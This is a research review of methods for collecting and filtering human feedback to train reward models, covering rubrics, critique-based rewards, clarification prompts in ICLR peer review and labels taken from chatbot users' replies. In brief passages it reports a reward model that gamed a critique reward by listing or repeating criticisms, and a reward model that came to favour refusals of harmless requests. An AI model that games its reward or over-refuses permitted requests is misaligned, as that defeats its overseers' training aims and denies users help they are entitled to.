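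The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences about the same prompts and answers. They also trained a model on one principle, helpfulness, using answers that all three annotators had judged helpful or all three had judged not helpful.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
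| Trained on all principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on all principles, tested with a principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The last row shows the main result, which is well ahead of the Bradley-Terry model. But part of the lead comes from the principle the researchers supplied at test time. With one fixed principle, the lead on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0, and the model does slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone. Some of the principles are also odd. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the researchers used "ethical compliance", which doesn't describe reasoning. The lead on RM-Bench holds up better, at 3.4 points with the fixed principle.

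On RM-Bench's hard items, the full method scored 80.5 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 64.2. On the easy items, the full method scored lower than the Bradley-Terry model, 85.5 to 89.2. A model that judges one named quality at a time may rely less on style, which would help when the wrong answer has the better style and hurt when the right answer does.

Wang and colleagues also varied the similarity threshold in the agreement step. A threshold of 0.7 left 95,000 principles and gave scores of 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench. The default of 0.8 left 33,000 and gave 83.6 and 76.3, while 0.9 left 11,000 and gave 81.9 and 73.7. They conclude that 0.8 best balances quantity and quality. The evidence for exactly 0.8 is weak, because the differences on RM-Bench are small, JudgeBench has only a few hundred items, and each figure comes from a single training run. A more striking result is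 that training on 11,000 principles, a third of the default number, lowered the RM-Bench score by less than two points.

No reported run omits the agreement step or restores the "helpfulness" or "partially" principles. The results support the whole method of training on named qualities, but they don't show what any one of the four filters contributed.

The researchers also trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B using a version of the reward model that reasons in writing before it answers. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests with a model as judge, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model instead raised it to 47.5. The comparison favors the principles, but the two reward models also differ in that only the first reasons at length.

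### Do reasons add anything to the choice?

Checking justifications is more worthwhile if they contain information that the vote lacks. In the Pairwise Justifier experiment, models that learned to imitate people's justifications judged answers less accurately than models that learned only the verdict. A later experiment from Alibaba used human reasons differently and got a better result.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their verdict matches the human label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses earns the reward half the time, however poor its critique is.

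The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a much smaller specialist model. The researchers treat the mismatched critiques as flawed, which is a little harsh, because a model may make a good point that the annotator missed.

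The researchers tested the matching method on 49 critiques that they had marked correct or incorrect by hand. When GPT-5-mini judged the critiques directly, it agreed with the hand marks 49% of the time. When it compared the main arguments in each critique with those in the human-written critique, agreement rose to 86%. The sample is tiny, but the large gap suggests that human reasons contain information a model can use to check another model's work.

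The new training reward has three cases:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × m if the verdict is right, where m is 1 for a critique that matches the human one and 0 otherwise.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A critique matches if its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's arguments that the person also made, with recall, the share of the person's arguments that the model found:

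F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a person makes two main points about the radiator answers. A model that makes only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. A model that makes one of them and adds two other points has a precision of 0.33 and the same recall, so its F1 is 0.4 and it gets no bonus, even if the added points are good.

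The penalty for extra arguments is meant to stop the model from listing as many criticisms as it can, which it learned to do when the researchers rewarded recall alone. Even with F1, long training runs led the model to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers had to instruct the scoring model to look for repetition.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. The researchers trained a second model on those pairs to predict the bonus for the rest, and kept updating it as the main model trained. They also trained a comparison model with the same data and settings but no bonus for critiques.

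The model with the bonus did better on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give its average as 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The comparison model averaged 61.6%, so the average gain is modest, at about 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 that their averages imply. The two models differ only in whether training used human reasons.

The critiques also became less vague. On held-out pairs, the model with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model trained on verdicts alone. The model with the bonus used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, while the verdict-only model relied more on "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". Training on verdicts alone seems to encourage general praise that a vagueness check would reject if a person wrote it.

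Rejecting weak justifications but keeping the votes leaves a dataset with critiques for only some pairs, which can hurt training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split the HelpSteer3 data in half, gave the critique bonus on one half and rewarded only the verdict on the other. This did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether, probably because the rewards on the two halves conflicted. Predicting the missing bonuses fixed the problem and worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. A developer who filters justifications this way would need a similar remedy to train with the critique bonus.

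Wang and colleagues acknowledge that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer well to people with different regional or cultural preferences. Rewarding a model for matching one annotator's arguments also teaches it to focus on what that annotator noticed. If most annotators comment on layout and few check facts, the bonus will reward the model for commenting on layout.

### Comparing filters on visual tasks

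These experiments don't settle whether developers should reject vague feedback before training. Jin and colleagues applied their check to a test set, the NVIDIA team varied only the agreement threshold, and the Alibaba team changed how training used the critiques without filtering out vague ones. A direct experiment would train the same reward model three times, once on all the pairs, once on only those with specific justifications, and once on a random selection the same size as that subset. Ali and colleagues' full-consensus test lacked this random control.

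An ordinary reward model isn't given the justifications, so rejecting vague ones can improve its accuracy only if they tend to come with worse votes. A developer could test this cheaply before training by having new annotators judge a few hundred of the same pairs. The test would compare how often they confirm the original choice when its justification was vague and when it was specific.

The closest controlled comparison of filters uses questions about images and preference pairs that came from models. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model write 32 answers to each question. They turned these answers into preference pairs in two ways and trained the same model on each set with DPO.

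One set relied on outcome-based filtering. Earlier methods of this kind sort answers by a coarse signal, such as whether the final answer is correct. The other relied on a rubric that advanced models wrote for each question, sometimes using a human reference answer. Each criterion covers a single checkable point and has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 three times, and the researchers take the median score. The chosen answer must satisfy nearly all the essential criteria, and the rejected one must clearly fail at least one or fall short on two.

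| Training | Diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Reasoning (M3CoT) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Outcome-based filtering | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric-based filtering | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Training on outcome-filtered data made the model worse than no training at all, while training on rubric-filtered data improved it slightly. This is plausibly because an answer can reach the right result by misreading the chart. An outcome filter may keep such an answer as a good example, but a rubric that checks the value read from the chart would catch the mistake. The Alibaba team similarly found that a correct verdict can come with a poor critique.

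The size of the gap is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues don't state alongside the results how many pairs each filter kept, so the amount of data may have differed. The rubric method also has rules that have little to do with criteria, such as a limit of two pairs per answer to keep the data varied. On the researchers' own larger test, the full method scored 61.0. It scored 58.4 without the rules about essential criteria and 59.3 without the limit on pairs per answer, so a good part of the benefit came from variety.

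## Asking people to be more specific

A developer who rejects a vague comment loses whatever the annotator had in mind. A clarification prompt, which asks the annotator to be more specific before the developer accepts the comment, may recover some of it. An annotator who left out a reason because they were in a hurry can add it in a sentence, but the prompt can't help if they never had one.

### Why feedback comes out vague

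Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about how they correct chatbots. Eleven regularly used chatbots for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like recommendations and general facts.

The researchers compared the feedback people described with four qualities of good feedback, which they took from research in education and psychology:

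- Goal-referenced feedback refers to the aim of the task and what would count as success.
- Actionable feedback explains what to change and how.
- Articulated feedback is clear and leaves little room for misreading.
- Progressive feedback continues over several rounds of revision, in manageable amounts.

The participants said they often gave both vague feedback, which isn't actionable, and ambiguous feedback, which isn't well articulated. They gave instructions like "Improve the flow", repeated the same request, or abandoned the conversation and started a new one.

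To explain this, Sharma and colleagues used the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, and identified four barriers. In each, a failure by the chatbot leads to worse feedback from the user:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts over.
- Verifiability: the chatbot makes things up, and checking takes so much effort that the user skips it.
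- Communication: the chatbot doesn't ask what an unclear remark means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

A clarification prompt could help most with the communication barrier. One participant knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the model understood. Some inexperienced users hadn't realized they could give feedback at all, and a question from the chatbot would at least have shown them that they could. A prompt would do less for people who think explaining isn't worth the effort.

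The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, open a side panel in which the model asked clarifying questions, or get advice on a message before sending it. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided the model's work.

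| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-referenced | 32% | 58% |
| Actionable | 66% | 91% |
| Articulated | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for articulated feedback. The tools therefore made feedback less vague, but there is no clear evidence that they made it less ambiguous. Participants still wrote messages like "trim to 950 words", which gives a precise length without saying what to cut.

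Some of the improvement comes from the interface. A comment attached to a highlighted sentence already shows where the problem is, even if the user writes only "too stiff". The system also added the highlighted text to the user's message, so if the researchers counted those characters, part of the extra length came from the model's own writing. Length is also a poor measure of progressive feedback, because a long message isn't the same as several rounds of revision. Since participants had all the tools at once, the results don't show how much the clarifying questions contributed.

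### The trial at ICLR 2025

A much larger experiment tested clarification prompts on their own, with scientific reviewers instead of chatbot users. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 papers for 2025 and assigned about four reviewers to each. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read the reviews and privately suggested improvements. It looked for vague comments, questions the submitted paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

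The system used five instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5:

1. Two instances separately read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores, and compared each criticism or question with a checklist.
2. A third merged their two lists of suggestions and removed duplicates.
3. A fourth checked the suggestions for accuracy and deleted trivial ones.
4. A fifth put the remaining suggestions into a standard format.

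Automated tests, also run by a language model, then blocked suggestions that merely praised the reviewer, gave advice to the paper's authors, repeated the original comment or had the wrong format. If the suggestions failed, the system started over, and if they failed again, it sent nothing.

Under the checklist, a specific comment says where the problem is, states it explicitly and explains why it matters, with an example of the problem and an example of a fix. When a reviewer writes that the numbers in a table "are not described", the model suggestion is to clarify whether this refers to what the values mean, their units or something else. An annotator's remark that an answer about radiators is "too basic" would meet almost none of these criteria.

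Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. The system could comment on all of a paper's reviews in one group, half in another and none in the third. It posted its suggestions an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see them, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

| What happened to the selected reviews | Number |
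|---|---|
| Selected for suggestions | 22,467 |
| System found nothing to suggest | 2,692 |
| Suggestions failed the automated tests | 829 |
| Reviewer received suggestions | 18,946 |
| Reviewer then revised the review | 5,031 |

Among reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This 17-point gap slightly overstates what the random assignment can prove, because the recipients don't include reviewers whose reviews were already good. A fairer comparison uses everyone selected to receive suggestions. Even if none of the selected reviewers who received nothing revised, 22.4% of the selected group did, so the system raised the rate by at least 13 points, a large effect for an optional message.

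Another run of Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked which suggestions reviewers had incorporated into their revised reviews, and counted 12,222 of the 69,836 sent, or about 18%. This count seems reliable, since the model's judgments matched the researchers' labels on 92% of 222 test items, and most of the mismatches were human mistakes.

### Were the revised reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues took these cases only from reviews where the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The result shows that reviews improve when the reviewer takes most of the advice, but it doesn't apply to the typical recipient, who made no changes.

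Length may also have influenced the comparison. Reviewers who revised their reviews after getting suggestions added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judging peer reviews were strongly influenced by length. Comparing the revised reviews with equally long ones from the control group would have helped distinguish detail from padding.

The suggestions had little visible effect on scores or acceptance decisions. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received suggestions edited at least one score, against 7.5% in the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. That difference isn't significant either, but given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from about zero to a rise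 of three percentage points.

Authors' replies to reviewers in the selected group were 48 words (6%) longer on average. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* notes that this group includes reviewers who ignored the suggestions, so the effect on those who used them may be larger.

The trial concerned peer review, and nobody trained a reward model on the results. It shows that some people become more specific when a system asks them to, but not that a model would learn better from what they add. Reviewers are experts who have just spent hours on a paper and can go back to it. An annotator who compared two short answers a minute ago may have much less to add, and an ordinary reward model does not use the annotator's justification.

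### Asking about one feature at a time

Asking people a question before they make a judgment can affect their vote. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried this with robots that learn from people. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to other people. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations how much distance from people matters.

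The robot scores a movement by adding up its features, such as distance from the laptop, each multiplied by a weight that it has to learn. An existing method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. Merker and colleagues use this information in two ways:

- Better starting beliefs: the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, forgets what the demonstrations suggested about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have a weight near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. These usually differ in a poorly taught feature.
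- An explanation: the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it.

In simulation, the better starting beliefs alone improved the score after five questions by an average of 13.0% across 20 versions of two tasks. The baseline was a standard method that also picks informative questions but treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on every feature. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a version where the demonstrator had neglected two features.

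Adding explanations gave mixed results in simulation. When only one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but performance fell as the robot asked more questions. This happened because a person who considers only one feature reveals nothing about how it trades off against the others.

Suppose a person compares two movements. Movement A stays one unit further from people, and movement B stays one unit further from the laptop. The person gives distance from people a weight of 0.4 and distance from the laptop a weight of 0.8. If they consider both, A scores 0.4 points lower than B, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 40% chance of being chosen. If they are told to consider only distance from people, A scores 0.4 points higher and its chance is 60%. The instruction reverses the likely answer even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

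Merker and colleagues' robot assumes that the answer concerns only the feature the robot named. A standard reward model would treat the answer as an overall preference and learn the wrong trade-off. A developer who tells annotators to focus on accuracy should therefore record that instruction with the vote.

In a study with 12 people, both the better starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned from ten comparisons, and each made the other more effective. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload people reported. But one participant didn't know how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features on their own.

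The conditions were favorable because the researchers told participants the four objectives in advance, showed them three good movements, and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. The study shows that explanations help people communicate a goal they already know. Because the researchers chose the goal, the study didn't test whether an explanation changes what people want.

### Rewriting the prompt before the comparison

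Sometimes the prompt is unclear. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, underspecified tasks contributed to about a fifth of disputed comparisons, including one with the prompt that told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. Clarifying the annotators' reasons wouldn't settle such a dispute, but rewriting the prompt might.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, tested this with a rubric for prompts. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and format consistency, and briefly explained each rating. The main experiments used no human feedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, selected which prompts to rewrite and later labeled the preference pairs.

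The model that the researchers want to train first writes two answers to a prompt. If the lower of the answers' two reward scores falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using the rubric's criticisms, and the model writes two new answers. This can happen up to three times. The last two answers form the preference pair.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO. Both columns show how often a judge model chose the Llama model's answers over those of a fixed competitor. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

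| Treatment of the training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 39.7% | 11.9% |
| Filtering by reward score | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 33.8% | 9.8% |
| Rewriting weak prompts with the rubric | 47.8% | 18.8% |

Repairing weak prompts worked much better than filtering them out. Training on the filtered data produced a worse model than training on the original data. But the filtered set was presumably smaller, and the comparison doesn't include a run that removed the same number of prompts at random.

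The rubric accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once. The AlpacaEval score rose to 16.2% without the rubric's criticisms and 19.5% with them, while MT-Bench scores were almost the same either way. When a rewrite made a prompt more specific, the answers' reward scores were no more likely to rise, with a correlation close to zero. Improvements in clarity, safety and answerability correlated positively with reward scores, but the correlations were below 0.1.

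The gain also depends on the reward model. When a different one labeled the pairs, rewriting raised the AlpacaEval score from 11.7% to 13.9%, a gain of about 2 points instead of 7, and the MT-Bench score fell by a point. Some of the original gain may therefore come from fitting the answers to ArmoRM's scoring, since the rewriting continued until ArmoRM gave both answers a good score or the rounds ran out.

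Rewriting can also change what the user asked. In a human check, only 88.4% of rewritten prompts kept the core of the task. Even faithful rewrites leave gaps in the training data. If every "Pretend you are a postgresql server" becomes "Reply only with what the server would display", the disagreement disappears, but so do the examples that could teach a model to handle the original wording, which real users will keep using. Lee and colleagues also found that a stricter threshold, which led to more rewriting, made one training method work less well, and they suspect that the answers became less varied.

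### The price of asking, and the people who don't answer

The ICLR system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,200 for the 22,467 selected reviews. That comes to 92 cents for each suggestion that reviewers used, and at most $3.85 for each additional review that someone revised. These figures exclude the reviewers' time. Rewriting a prompt cost Lee and colleagues about a quarter of a cent, so one pass over their 32,000 prompts would cost around $83. Clarifying a comment on two short chatbot answers should cost closer to a quarter of a cent than to 50 cents, since the model wouldn't have to read a whole paper.

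The human effort probably matters more. Nine of the 20 people who tried FeedbackGPT felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them, and ratings for productivity and final text quality were almost the same as with ChatGPT. In Merker and colleagues' study, people who answered a robot's questions by comparing two options reported far less physical effort than an earlier group who had guided a robot by hand, although the difference in overall workload was not significant.

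Nearly three quarters of the ICLR reviewers who received suggestions made no revision. If the conference had accepted only reviews that the system passed or the reviewer revised, it would have lost up to 66% of the selected reviews. That would have been a mistake, because a suggestion about one comment doesn't make the whole review vague. A developer who sends clarification prompts and discards every comment whose author doesn't answer would make the same mistake.

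The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that they may already have been more organized and engaged. Among paid annotators, those who don't answer might include people who work fastest, write in a second language or have moved to another project. A developer can pay annotators to answer, which a conference generally doesn't do with reviewers. If it doesn't, keeping the votes they don't clarify at a lower weight would reduce coverage less than deleting them.

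### Invented reasons and leading questions

A person who must give a reason may make one up. The ICLR trial didn't test for this, but its published examples show how hard it would be to detect. One reviewer objected to a strong assumption behind three theorems. When the system asked why the assumption was a problem, the reviewer named two earlier works that go beyond it and pointed to a specific appendix. The system's suggestion had mentioned none of these, so the question drew out real knowledge.

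Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system offered two example questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The reviewer may well have agreed with the questions, but the new text doesn't show what they thought. The count of 12,222 suggestions includes both kinds of revision.

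The system's instructions partly address this risk. In one example, a reviewer calls a method "not innovative enough" and admits to not being an expert. The instructions recommend asking for an explanation anyway, which could encourage the reviewer to invent one, but also suggesting that the reviewer turn an uncertain point into a question. Annotators need a similar option, such as a button marked "I have nothing to add". This would let them decline to give a reason, just as "can't tell" let people decline to vote in the 2017 robot experiments.

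Reviewers who revised were also more likely than other recipients to raise their confidence scores. They chose to revise, so the difference may only reflect the kind of people who do. But if writing out a reason makes people more certain whether or not the reason is sound, neither a longer justification nor greater confidence would be good evidence that the vote is correct.

The unchanged average scores are reassuring because they suggest that the system changed reviewers' reasons more than their verdicts. Verdicts may change more when AI gives more help. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) studied AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and concluded that they boosted papers' scores and acceptance rates. The 2025 system may have had less influence because it commented on finished reviews and had no access to the scores.

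A developer could test for both problems on a small sample. To measure how often annotators invent reasons, they could show annotators the opposite of the choice they made, ask them to explain it, and count how many defend it. To measure steering, they could randomly assign annotators who called the shorter radiator answer "too basic" to one of two questions: "What is too basic about it?" or "Is it too basic because it leaves out the hot water?" If many more people in the second group mention hot water, the difference comes from the question.

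## Users' remarks in conversation: which ones become training data

A person who tells a chatbot "That's wrong" or "Thanks, that worked" has judged an answer without being asked. Researchers call such remarks implicit feedback. They cost almost nothing to collect and come from people who actually needed the answer. But most of users' replies aren't judgments, so a developer who wants to train on conversations first has to decide which remarks count as feedback.

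### Five levels of satisfaction

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each reply into one of five levels by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous answer.

| Level | Example of a reply | Score in training |
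|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Excluded |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

This check tests whether the user's attitude is clear. It doesn't test agreement between people, since only one person replies to each answer. It also doesn't remove feedback for being vague. "This is wrong" is very vague, but it is kept because it counts as a rejection.

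In a preliminary sample of 10,000 replies, the same model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read some of these replies themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were follow-up questions on the same subject.

Peng and colleagues thought some users approved of an answer even when their reply was neutral. They relabelled a neutral reply as positive if the user clearly approved of an answer within two turns of it and the two messages were similar enough in meaning. A small language model measured the similarity, and the threshold was 0.6 out of 1. The relabelling recovered about 12,310 replies and increased the number of positive examples by 29%.

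Suppose a tenant gets instructions for bleeding a radiator, asks "Which way do I turn the key on the radiator?" and then writes "Thanks, the radiator is warm now." The rule could count the question as approval of the first answer, but the tenant may have asked because that answer didn't say which way to turn the key. The researchers checked 20 cases, and 90% supported their assumption. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 70% to 97%, so between a few hundred and 3,700 of the recovered labels may be wrong.

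Users often object when a model declines a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those objections without correction learns to penalize refusals. The researchers also used gpt-oss-120b to find negative replies to such refusals, then corrected about 572 labels.

Finally, they excluded the replies that were still neutral because these gave no clear signal, which left about 186,000 instances. If the preliminary percentages held for the full data, they excluded roughly 600,000 to 850,000 neutral replies, or three to five for each one kept.

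### When the judge uses its own opinion

The sorting prompt contains a rule that weakens the claim that these labels are human. When a user's reply is unclear, the judge may base the label on the quality of the model's answer instead. It can record positive engagement if it finds the answer correct, helpful and well structured, or explicit rejection if it finds the answer misleading, wrong or unsafe. A reply such as "Okay, next question" can therefore be labelled as approval or rejection, although the user expressed neither.

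The rule conflicts with the rest of the prompt, where Peng and colleagues tell the judge to rely only on strong evidence and warn that dissatisfied users often ask follow-up questions too. The rule is also optional, so its wording doesn't show how often the judge used it.

The fallback rule, which let the judge rate the answer, may have had a large effect. If 12,310 replies increased the positive examples by 29%, there were about 42,000 positive examples before the recovery step, and so about 131,000 negative ones, or one positive for every three negatives. The preliminary sample had one for every 17. Both prompts counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive, so that category can't explain the difference. Other changes in the wording may have contributed, but the most obvious explanation is the fallback, which the preliminary prompt lacked.

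Every label that came from the fallback was gpt-oss-120b's judgment of a person's conversation. Peng and colleagues' claim that they needed no human-labelled preference pairs still holds, but to the extent that the judge relied on its own assessment of answers, the reward model learned that assessment, which a developer could have obtained without any user replies. A developer could measure this by sorting the same replies without the fallback, counting how many labels change and training a second reward model on the result.

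### How well the reward model worked

Each label applies to a single answer and not to a pair, so the usual Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fit. The reward model instead estimates three probabilities, that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is

R = 1 + P(score > 1) + P(score > 2) + P(score > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. When the recorded label is 3, training pushes the first two probabilities toward 1 and the third toward 0. This method uses the order of the levels without assuming they are evenly spaced.

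The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models, including Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which NVIDIA built in the HelpSteer2-Preference project. PPE is a test with one part based on people's preferences and another on checkable correctness.

| Test | WildReward (8B) | Nemotron (70B) | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
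| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 47.8 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |

WildReward ranked first on two tests that reward factual accuracy over style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, but the fallback could also explain the results, since an AI judge that checks answers for correctness would push them in the same direction. WildReward ranked in the middle on the part of PPE that measures people's preferences, where human feedback should help most.

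The comparison is also uneven because WildReward started from Qwen3, which is newer than the models its competitors started from. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs would have shown how much of the result came from the users' replies.

In one experiment, researchers built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. Reward models trained on the sets with more users consistently did better. More users also bring a wider range of requests, so the gain may not come only from their opinions.

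The researchers also removed the two refinement steps in turn. They tested the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench's normal items.

| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without recovered approval | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without refusal check | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
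| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, raised accuracy on harmful requests by 62 points. It also lowered accuracy by 25 points on harmless requests, where the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Peng and colleagues stress the gain but don't discuss this loss. On balance the correction helped, but much of its effect was to make the reward model favour refusals in general. So few labels could do this because WildChat contains few refusals, which left hardly any other examples to contradict them.

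Recovered approval made a smaller difference, two points each on chat and mathematics. These are single training runs, and the ablation doesn't cover the fallback or the exclusion of neutral replies.

Peng and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, with fresh answers at each step. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the scores came from ArmoRM, one of the conventional reward models, so the labels are useful regardless of their source.

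### Does it help to know what the user wanted?

WildReward uses only the user's attitude. A complaint often also explains what was wrong, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether using that explanation improves training. They took answers that had drawn complaints, from WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacements, one based only on the user's original request and the other also based on the first answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on the original requests and the new answers, with 20,000 conversations in each set.

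The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both, using a different scale for each.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
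| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Compared with asking a stronger model for a new answer, using the content of users' complaints raised the scores of both Vicuna and Mistral on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, the MT-Bench gain was smaller for Vicuna and disappeared for Mistral, and WildBench scores were again lower.

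Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Their training method makes this likely. Suppose someone asks for a radiator guide, gets five steps and then asks for more detail. The model is then trained to answer the original request in detail, though the user hadn't yet asked for any. If the next user wants five short steps, this training makes the answer worse.

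Finding the complaints was also difficult. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, counting rephrased requests as feedback. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the same conversations into positive, negative and no feedback, it was right only 55% of the time. WildReward's judge was a newer model, and Peng and colleagues found it accurate on the samples they read. Still, the share of replies that counts as feedback depends on whether a rephrased question is treated as a complaint or just as the next question.

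### Faults that users notice and models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier studies undervalued complaints because language models did the scoring. To test this, they needed answers with known faults. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and good answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four separate ways:

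- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It left out an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits which accounts the command deletes.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a similar but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, such as "only if true" to "only if false".

This produced 2,000 damaged answers. People checked 64 of them and confirmed that 92% were wrong. Gemini also wrote a casual complaint about each fault at three levels of detail. The most specific explained the fix, the next only identified the problem, and the vaguest amounted to "Nope." Gemini had introduced the faults itself, so it had exact information about what was wrong when it wrote the feedback in this part.

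A second model then tried to improve each damaged answer, with or without the complaint, and a stronger model judged whether it had fixed the fault.

| Complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" and nothing more | 89.7% | 59.5% |
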